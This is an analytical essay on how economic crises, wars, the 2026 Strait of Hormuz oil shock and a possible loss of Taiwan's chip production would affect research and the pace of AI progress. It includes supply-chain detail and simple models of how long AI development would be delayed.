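Some crises have been good for research. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that American technology advanced faster during the Great Depression than in any comparable period of the twentieth century. He measured multifactor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Outside farming and government, it grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0 per cent in the booming 1920s and 1.9 per cent from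 1948 to 1973.

The Great Depression, the worst economic crisis in American history, did not drive the country's researchers out of their profession. Research staff in American manufacturing increased from about 11,000 in 1933 to almost 28,000 in 1940. Not all of the productivity growth came from laboratories, since the government was also building roads that made trucking much more efficient.

War had a different effect. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed much of America's wartime research. The office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and paid for work on radar, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. Places that received more of this money later produced more patents in the same technologies, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s.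 But Field's figures show that productivity grew more slowly between 1941 and 1948. Wartime spending sped up the development of technologies the armed forces wanted, while progress in many civilian industries was delayed.

In both American cases, someone could still pay for research. During the war it was the government, and in the 1930s it was mainly companies such as DuPont, which could still sell their products and defend their patents in court. Soviet institutes had depended on one budget, and no Russian company could replace it. Ganguli's results support this explanation better than a comparison of countries could, because grant winners and those who just missed out lived through the same political upheaval. A year's pay made a large difference to whether they continued in research.

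Research needs funders who also want the researchers to stay. A government with plenty of money can still do great damage to research, as Nazi Germany did when it expelled its own scientists.

### Russian AI after 2022

Russia's experience after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 comes closer to a test of the effects on AI itself. The Russian state did not fail, and it had money to spend, but within months it lost skilled workers and access to chips. Its computing industry already had problems before the invasion. T-invariant's *Sanity Check* (2024) blames the security services for ruining the supercomputer business after 2012. The founder of T-Platforms, one of the country's two leading supercomputer builders, was jailed.

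Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year and not returned. He added that most of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. The government had hardly tried to keep its scientists in the 1990s, but this time it tried to keep the remaining IT specialists with cheap mortgages, exemptions from military service and tax relief for their employers.

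Chips were harder to replace. The United States and its allies banned exports of advanced processors to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making new Elbrus processors, which were designed by a Moscow company that had grown out of Babayan's work for Sun. No Russian factory could make chips as advanced. Smugglers filled part of the gap. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent more than 1,000 powerful Dell servers to Russia within five months. Such routes are expensive and unreliable, and can hardly supply the huge clusters of chips that frontier AI requires.

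Yandex, often called Russia's Google, had been the country's strongest AI company. In November 2021 its best supercomputer ranked 19th in the world, and in June 2022 the company released a language model with 100 billion parameters, one of the largest then available to download. But its parent company was Dutch, with shares listed in New York, and could not go on owning a Russian search engine that had to follow wartime censorship. In 2024 the parent sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5 billion, after the Russian government had insisted on a discount of at least half.

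The parent company kept a data centre in Finland, several smaller businesses and about 1,300 staff, and renamed itself Nebius. It now rents out AI computing power. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to buy at least $17 billion of computing power from it over several years, more than three times the sale price of the Russian business. Nebius could buy Nvidia's newest chips and borrow from Western investors, neither of which it could have done from Moscow.

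AI work in Russia continued. Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank still train language models, and another bank, T-Bank, built its models on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Russian companies can therefore offer useful AI products without competing at the frontier. Russia lost chips and people at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes to its companies' lag. Russia was not a leader in 2021 either, before these losses. The episode had very little effect on AI worldwide, and some of the lost capacity reappeared in Finland and the Netherlands.

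### When AI systems do part of the research

All these cases come from a time when people did nearly all the thinking. AI systems now do a growing share of research, including research on AI, and this could change which losses hurt most. A standard formula from economics shows how:

output = people^a × equipment^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight of people in producing research. If a is 0.8, losing 10 per cent of the people cuts output by about 8 per cent, while losing 10 per cent of the equipment cuts it by about 2 per cent, which is close to the four-to-one ratio Waldinger found. If AI took over so much of the work that a fell to 0.2, the two effects would be reversed. Nobody has measured a for an AI company, and the true relationship is surely more complicated. But if research comes to depend more on chips, a country that kept its researchers and lost its data centres would be worse off than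 the German evidence suggests.

Rescue would also cost more. Soros's $500 grants came to about $13 million in total. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts, which is no longer large for AI, uses about $53 million worth of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so $13 million would cover about three months of its electricity. Many scientists in the 1990s accepted lower pay, took second jobs or worked for nothing for a while, but a power company is less likely to wait for its money.

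A company can copy a trained model, which gives AI a great advantage over people in a crisis. The model's files fit on a few disks, and it can run in any country that has suitable chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, already exist in so many copies that no single state's failure could destroy them. The most capable models are easier to lose, because companies guard them closely and keep them in few places. A company that expected trouble could move the files abroad, but its government might forbid that, or a sudden breakdown might leave no time.

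Copying a research group's files does not preserve everything its staff know. Someone still has to choose which experiments to run, recognise when a training run is going wrong and keep thousands of chips working together. Much of the knowledge needed for these jobs is unwritten, like the knowledge that made the Elbrus designers worth hiring after their computers were obsolete. As AI systems learn to do these jobs, a research group will depend less on keeping its staff together and more on having electricity and chips.

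## What the oil shock of 2026 did to the AI industry

When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, during the AI boom, it threatened supplies of both electricity and chips. The strait's oil traffic fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted* (2026). The strait had also carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG).

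The shock works as a natural experiment because AI companies neither caused the war nor chose its timing. It has no control group, but forecasts from before the war give a rough idea of what would have happened without it.

Early warnings, such as Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026), focused on Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, two South Korean companies dominate memory chips, and both places import much of their fuel through the strait.

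### Gas for power stations

LNG provided nearly 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and about a third of that gas came from Qatar. About 16 per cent of Taiwan's electricity depended on Qatari gas, according to Simorre (2026) in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*. Taiwan stored only enough LNG to last about 11 days without any imports. If it lost only the Qatari gas, the stored LNG would cover the shortfall for about a month (11 / 0.34 ≈ 32 days), long enough for tankers to arrive from elsewhere.

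TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (May 2026) treats unreliable power as a bigger danger to chipmakers than expensive oil or scarce helium. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, each draw around a megawatt, and a brief dip in voltage can ruin the wafers being processed.

Taiwan's power did not fail. CPC, the state company that imports all the island's LNG, bought replacement cargoes at very high prices. Some had been heading for Japan and South Korea, which reportedly agreed to the change partly because they also wanted Taiwan to keep making chips. By early April the government had secured enough gas for April and May. It also asked a coal-fired plant to produce more, and Taipower, the state electricity company, applied to restart a nuclear plant that had closed in 2025.

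Qatar's exports recovered slowly. Iranian strikes had destroyed about 17 per cent of its LNG export capacity, and the Qatari state company expected repairs to take three to five years. MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that no Qatar-linked LNG tanker visibly crossed the Strait of Hormuz in August, though some may have sailed with their tracking systems off. By 25 September, traffic was at its highest in more than two months, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (2026). Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026) reports that Taiwan's supply was still stable in late July, when the government brought its winter planning forward because the conflict had spread to the Red Sea.

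The Taiwanese state absorbed much of the cost. In April, Taipower expected to pay almost $3 billion extra for fuel in 2026. By August the estimate had risen to $3.77 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government proposed an extra budget of $19.8 billion, nearly 70 per cent of it for energy subsidies and investment, as Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* reports. On 30 November, CPC said that LNG supply was still very uncertain and that its pricing formula would have raised prices for every type of customer. But it left December prices unchanged and covered the difference itself, according to 蕃新聞's *中油公布12月天然氣價格 民生、工業及電業用戶均不調整* (2026).

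Taiwan, unlike Sri Lanka, could afford to hold prices down like this. Taipower's extra fuel bill for the year equals about two weeks of TSMC's profit at its third-quarter rate. TSMC did not pay that bill, however, and Simorre points out that taxpayers were in effect subsidising large industrial users. The losses also left CPC and Taipower with less to spend on gas storage and the grid, which Taiwan would need in a worse crisis.

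South Korea gets nearly a third of its electricity from gas and requires its state gas company to store only about nine days' supply. But nuclear and coal plants generate more than half of its power, so it had more to fall back on than Taiwan.

### Helium

Some of the most alarming predictions were about helium. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and machinery and to find leaks, and no other gas can replace it at an affordable price. A physicist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

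Qatar extracts helium from its natural gas and supplied 35 per cent of the world's total, according to *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026) by the energy research group EPRINC. In March, EPRINC estimated that chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea relied on Qatar for up to half of their helium. That estimate was much too low for Taiwan, which got 86 per cent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, according to customs data that Simorre compiled. The data cover several rare gases, but nearly all of the total is helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) gives a similar figure of nearly 88 per cent, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, so Taiwan's dependence on Qatar had grown sharply shortly before it lost that supply.

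Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China temporarily banned exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had warned in June that helium was an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

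The chip factories kept running. By mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang 2026) reported that chipmakers in all three places had avoided broad disruption as of the end of that month. In November about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply was still cut off, but a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had heard of no plant closures.

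Stockpiles helped at first. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors on 16 April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, as Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026) reports. Long contracts and several years of oversupply also reduced the impact, according to ORF Middle East.

Recycling made the stocks last longer. After earlier shortages, TSMC had expanded its equipment for recovering used helium, which can capture up to 80 to 90 per cent of the gas. A factory that recovers 80 per cent needs only a fifth as much new helium, so a stock that would otherwise last one month lasts five, or ten if the factory recovers 90 per cent.

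Chipmakers could also outbid other buyers, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip, even after its price roughly doubled. Makers of chips, flat screens and fibre-optic cable together account for only 17 per cent of helium demand, so even without Qatar the world produced almost four times what they needed. Smaller companies that make cheaper chips often lack recycling equipment and have thinner margins. A Taiwanese industry expert quoted by Simorre said these companies faced longer delivery times and falling profits.

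Taiwan now depends on American helium and would have few suppliers left if the United States restricted exports, as Russia and China had done. The United States sold its federal helium system, including the reserve, to a private company in 2024, and its Energy Department did not list helium as a critical material until October 2026. But the United States has good reason not to restrict exports, since American AI companies are among TSMC's main customers.

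### Chemicals, freight and capital

Chipmakers also clean wafers with sulphur-based chemicals and coat them with light-sensitive materials made from petrochemicals, and much of the sulphur and bromine they use passed through the strait. In April, Huang expected some chemicals and gases to become more expensive and thought this might reduce profits, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, but any effect of more expensive chemicals was too small to stand out. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that managers attributed the pressure on margins mainly to the company's newest manufacturing process and its expensive overseas factories.

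Gulf smelters make 8 to 9 per cent of the world's aluminium, which builders use in data centres for cables, racks and cooling equipment. Chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre, so even a steep rise in the price of aluminium adds little to the total.

Air freight looked more vulnerable, because chips and servers often travel by plane and the Middle East was the largest exporter of jet fuel in 2025. By June, record production in the United States, higher output in Europe and new exports from Nigeria had greatly eased the shortage, according to the IEA. Even a large rise in freight rates would also add little to the cost of AI hardware. If a $300,000 server weighs 130 kilograms and flies for $5 a kilogram, doubling the rate adds $650, or about 0.2 per cent of the server's price.

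Investors were frightened at first. South Korean shares fell by more than 12 per cent on 4 March, the worst drop in the country's history. But the largest technology companies could pay for much of their construction out of profits, and kept spending. Before the war, Amazon had planned about $200 billion of capital investment for 2026. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that its commitment was $220 billion by September, mostly for new infrastructure.

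### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war damaged some computing capacity directly. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

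AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. This protects well against independent accidents. If each of two zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, both would fail in the same month only once in 10,000 months. But an attacker can hit both on the same day. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, interrupting computing, storage and database services. A ride-hailing company, two payment firms and several large banks reported problems.

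The damage lasted much longer than most outages. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones. It had also given up on data held only in Bahrain, where damage across several zones exceeded what its backup systems could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening, and the Emirates was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

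The attack did little harm to frontier AI, because these sites mainly served businesses in the region and the largest AI data centres were elsewhere. That year, Amazon announced plans to invest about $18 billion in data centres in Louisiana alone. A similar attack in a few years could do far more damage, because American companies and the Emirates agreed in 2025 to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi.

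### Chip sales and AI progress

TSMC's forecasts offer the best available comparison with a year without war. Tom's Hardware provides the April figures below and the company's earlier expectations, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) provides the October figures.

| Date of forecast | Expected revenue growth in 2026 | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 30% | $52–56 billion |
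| April | More than 30% | Near the top of $52–56 billion |
| October | About 44% | $60–64 billion |

TSMC (2026) reported in May that its April revenue was slightly lower than in March and 17.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with 29.9 per cent growth over the first four months. Monthly figures vary a lot, so this was weak evidence of damage from the oil shock. Third-quarter revenue was 50.9 per cent higher than a year earlier in Taiwanese currency, or 41.2 per cent in dollars. Quarterly profit was the highest ever, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to strong demand for AI.

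Revenue depends on prices as well as output, so these figures don't prove that TSMC made 41 per cent more chips, but they do make a serious loss of production unlikely. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that demand still far exceeded supply, so the company would have lost sales if its factories had stopped. Nobody knows whether TSMC would have grown by 46 per cent without the war, so the war may still have slowed its growth a little.

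AI systems also improved faster than most people had expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By September the best models scored 94 per cent.

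These results are weaker evidence about the shock than they appear, because models released by September had probably trained mostly on chips made before the war. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and then other companies have to package it, build it into a server and install it before a training run can begin. If a helium shortage had cut chip production in the spring, the effect on AI capabilities might not have appeared until 2027. TSMC's sales are a better early sign, and they point to more compute in 2027.

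AI also kept getting cheaper to use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

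A fall this rapid can hide a large rise in energy prices. Semafor puts energy at half of a data centre's operating costs. If its price doubled, those costs would rise by 50 per cent. At Epoch AI's rate, the time needed to make up for this is

t = ln(1.5) / ln(13) ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months. The real effect would be smaller still, because operating costs exclude the chips themselves. The calculation applies to the cost of using AI at a fixed level of ability, and the cost of training the most advanced models can rise even while that falls.

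Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, not because of the oil shock. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Why AI kept going, and what a worse shock would change

Stockpiles gave companies and governments a few weeks or months to find other suppliers, and high profits let them pay what those suppliers asked. Before the war, the world had 8.2 billion barrels of oil in storage and was producing more than it used. Much of the shortage fell on buyers with less money, such as Bangladesh, which had to ration gas. LNG trades on a world market, so some of the gas that Taiwan secured would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

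The industry's location also helped. Most frontier AI companies train their models in the United States, where power stations burn domestic gas. Exports to Europe and Asia can push up American gas prices to some extent, and Semafor expected them to. But gas must be liquefied before it can be shipped, and export terminals were already working close to capacity before the war, so exports had little room to grow.

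A longer closure would probably have hurt AI later than other industries. Some industry sources told Simorre that chip shortages could appear if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, but they expected manufacturers to favour their most valuable customers. Makers of cars and consumer electronics would then run short of chips before AI companies.

A shock that disrupted more shipping routes would be more dangerous than one that lasted longer. Taiwan was able to replace Qatari gas because tankers from Australia and America could still reach its ports. It has since agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan LNG project and buy 6 million tonnes a year once production begins, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). That gas will avoid the Gulf, but it still has to arrive by sea. If no ships could reach Taiwan, it would have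 only its 11 days of stored gas.

Power failures in South Korea could halt production of AI chips even if TSMC kept operating. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix together hold 80 per cent of that market, according to ORF Middle East. Demand from AI data centres had caused a shortage of memory chips before the war, and SK Hynix expected it to last until at least 2027, so customers had little spare supply.

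No state central to the AI supply chain failed in 2026. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all kept functioning, and Taiwan held local elections in November. The year is therefore good evidence that AI development can withstand severe energy strain while capable states protect its supplies, but we can't learn from it what would happen if one of those states broke down. Taiwan had about a month to replace its Qatari gas, and it managed this because a state company could find the cargoes, friendly governments were willing to give some up, and the treasury could pay.

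## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to AI progress

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the fuel shipments that kept Taiwan's chip factories running in 2026, and would do more direct damage to the supply of AI chips than any other political breakdown. How far this would set AI back depends on how long the supply was disrupted and how much AI could improve without those chips.

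### What still depends on the island

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips. In August 2025, it made virtually all of the processors that train and run leading AI models, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). That share has probably fallen a little since. TrendForce (2025) reports that by December 2025, TSMC's first Arizona factory was making some of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports that the factory also supplies Apple with that number of chips, but the same amount of silicon would make far fewer AI processors, because each uses many times as much as a phone chip.

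The schedule below combines a TSMC statement reposted on the forum SemiWiki with two later reports, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). A smaller nanometre (nm) number means a newer process.

| Arizona factory | Process | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
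| Second | 3 nm | Equipment arriving; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Newer than 3 nm | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Newer than 3 nm | Site preparation under way by July |
| Fifth | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |

In 2025, TSMC expected the finished site to make around 30 per cent of its most advanced chips. It has since raised its planned spending there from $165 billion to $265 billion. It is also preparing to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto, Japan (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*). But most of its production will stay in Taiwan for years, and 13 advanced factories and packaging plants are under construction there, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's second quarter.

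Packaging is a weak point even for chips made in America. An AI processor is useless until a packaging plant has joined it to its memory, and TSMC's method for this, CoWoS, depends on plants in Taiwan. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that chips made in Arizona go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TrendForce reported that only parts of TSMC's planned American packaging site might be running before 2029. If a blockade began tomorrow, TSMC could keep making processors in Arizona, but nobody could package them in large numbers. Intel and others also do advanced packaging, but they would first have to adapt designs made for TSMC's method.

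Factories elsewhere also have little spare capacity. TSMC's chairman said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build and that most of the company's 2026 spending would not raise output before 2028. The current chip shortage has already held AI companies back without a war, and Stratechery blames it on TSMC's cautious investment, which was nearly flat between 2022 and 2024.

### Blockade, damage and seizure

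A blockade would leave the factories intact but short of fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan stores 11 days of gas, and rationing could extend that only by a limited amount. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so output would recover some months after ships returned. The world might therefore lose nine months of Taiwan's chips in a six-month blockade.

A blockade could also end in a deal. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might use pressure short of invasion to gain better access to Taiwanese production, for example by getting the United States to loosen its export controls. Some AI development would then move to China rather than slow down.

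Damage to the factories would last much longer. Yadav and Reason, who examined Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, report that TSMC owns half of the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, so replacing them all would take years. Investors might also refuse to rebuild in Taiwan while another attack was possible.

If China captured the factories undamaged, it might still be unable to run them. Yadav and Reason give several reasons:

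- Lithography machines need constant attention and might not work properly for even a day without it. ASML would probably withdraw its engineers and stop sending parts.
- Taiwanese staff could sabotage small but essential items, such as the photomasks that carry a chip's pattern.
- Some of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and they might flee or refuse to cooperate.
- Foreign suppliers could cut off raw materials.

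Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, because doing so would wreck its economy, damage morale and probably not deter China. They find quiet sabotage more credible. They also doubt that anyone could evacuate the right engineers in time, which weakens the case that captured factories would be worthless. With enough cooperation from staff, China might eventually make older types of chips there. American AI companies would lose their supply either way, because China would have no reason to make processors for its rivals.

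### How long the chips might be missing

The most pessimistic estimate comes from a 2022 interview on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter. Its host, Jordan Schneider, wrote that losing Taiwan's chip industry could push world chip production down to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. His guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, thought the world would be at least a decade behind. He said new factories in America, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years to build and might then produce too many faulty chips, because TSMC guards its methods closely and its engineers might be out of reach.

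The interview took place before the Arizona factory opened. That factory now contributes to TSMC's profits, so the company's methods can work abroad, at least with help from Taiwan. Schneider's figure also covers all kinds of chips. AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the remaining chips, so their supply should fall by less than the total and recover sooner.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who argued in 2023 that transformative AI by 2043 was very unlikely, expected the loss of TSMC to delay AI progress by a handful of years. In their account, Nvidia would need to bid for space in Samsung's factories, and Samsung would need to get out of promises to other customers. Engineers would then have to redesign the processors for Samsung's process, make new masks and reduce the number of faulty chips. Samsung would also have to build more factories, since TSMC's other customers would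 turn to it too.

A critic objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and had recently made Nvidia's best processors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI could advance without TSMC but maintained that losing it would cause a delay. The AI boom has since weakened one part of their argument and strengthened another. They doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, but AI companies can now afford to pay far more than phone makers for scarce capacity. They also warned that if AI chips filled Samsung's factories as well as TSMC's, there would be nowhere to move production. Demand now far exceeds supply, so the industry is closer to that point than it was in 2023.

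*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a much shorter estimate of 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC. It seems plausible that they could match its technology in that time, since Samsung and Intel are not far behind, but matching its volume would take longer because building new factories alone takes two to three years even in peacetime.

### From missing chips to delayed AI

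Two years without new chips could delay AI by less than two years, because researchers also find ways to get more out of each chip. A common simplification is that an AI system's ability depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Let compute grow at rate c and efficiency at rate a, where each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Normally, effective compute grows at rate c + a.

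If compute stops growing for n years while algorithms improve as before, effective compute ends up n × c below its old path. Once growth resumes at the old rate, closing that gap takes

delay = n × c / (c + a)

If compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their logarithmic growth rates are c = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A two-year stop in compute growth then delays AI by about 1.1 years (2 × 1.39 / 2.49).

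Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At these rates, a two-year stop in compute growth would again delay AI progress by about 1.1 years. The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain, and across its 95 per cent range the delay runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 years.

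Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Leading companies have outpaced that by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a two-year stop in that growth would delay AI progress by about 0.8 years, because algorithms would account for more of normal progress.

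The formula applies only to levels of ability that AI would have reached well after the stop began, because a system that needed only chips already in data centres might arrive on time. The formula also assumes that compute immediately returns to its old growth rate. This is reasonable after a blockade, when intact factories restart, but too optimistic if a rebuilt industry had to start small. But governments might subsidise a crash programme that grew faster than before.

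### Whether algorithms would keep improving

The assumption most likely to make these delays too short is that algorithms would improve just as fast without new chips. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need compute. If algorithmic progress slows to a rate a′ during the stop, the formula becomes

delay = n × (c + a − a′) / (c + a)

The table uses fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

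| Time without growth in compute | Delay if algorithms improve at full speed | Delay at half speed | Delay if they stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 months | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 5 years |

Whitfill and colleagues' model points towards the right-hand column. They measure AI ability by "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, new algorithms come only from experiments, and good ideas can get harder to find. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time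 horizon's.

In that model, progress would eventually almost stop if compute stopped growing. The slowdown takes some months to set in, so a short blockade would do less harm than the last column implies. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute to new algorithms. In that version, halving compute growth slowed progress by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same equation, if companies kept hiring as before, stopping compute growth completely would slow progress by about 90 per cent, and a two-year stop would delay progress by about 1.8 years.

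They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. As predicted, time horizon rose with compute in roughly the same way in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and ability. The delay after a chip stop depends on whether the search for better algorithms also relies on compute, which they did not test.

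Whitfill and colleagues also projected what would happen if compute kept growing but more slowly, using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80 per cent reliability seven years late. A permanent slowdown can delay progress more than a temporary stop, because the gap keeps widening. If the chip industry recovered from a war but grew more slowly afterwards, most of the delay might come after the fighting had ended.

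A cut in research compute can also be a deliberate policy. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies limit the share of compute they spend on making models more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64 per cent, so a cap of 15 per cent would cut that share by more than three-quarters. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. That is a modest delay for so large a cut, but the companies would still receive new chips, which they would not after losing Taiwan's supply.

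Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems doing algorithm research could speed each other up without more hardware. It treats the need for compute as the best objection to this idea but argues that a lack of compute might not hold progress back until late in the process. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such speed-up happens. If AI systems raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year and kept it there throughout a two-year stop, the stop would delay progress by only about 0.8 years. As AI takes over more research, the effect of a stop will depend on whether better ideas can replace experiments, which nobody has measured at a leading company.

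### Why a training pause costs so little

Anthropic has decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. By comparison, the first formula gives a delay of about 24 days for a chip stop that removes six weeks of growth in compute.

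The difference arises mainly because Anthropic keeps its chips. Its researchers can use them for experiments, and what they learn can improve the postponed model. A halt in chip supply would leave less compute for every use, including experiments.

Restricting the use of new AI systems in research has a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule making companies wait before using each new system for research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126, partly because the wait recurs with every new system. During each wait, though, companies could keep using their previous system, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates depend heavily on one group's view of how AI speeds up research, so they are better for comparing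 policies than for predicting dates.

### The chips that already exist

Some existing AI chips would fail while no new ones arrived. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of processors would have such a fault each year, although a restart or repair fixes many of them. If all the faults were permanent, they would add only about three weeks to the delay caused by a two-year halt in chip supply, but more than a third of the chips would be gone after five years.

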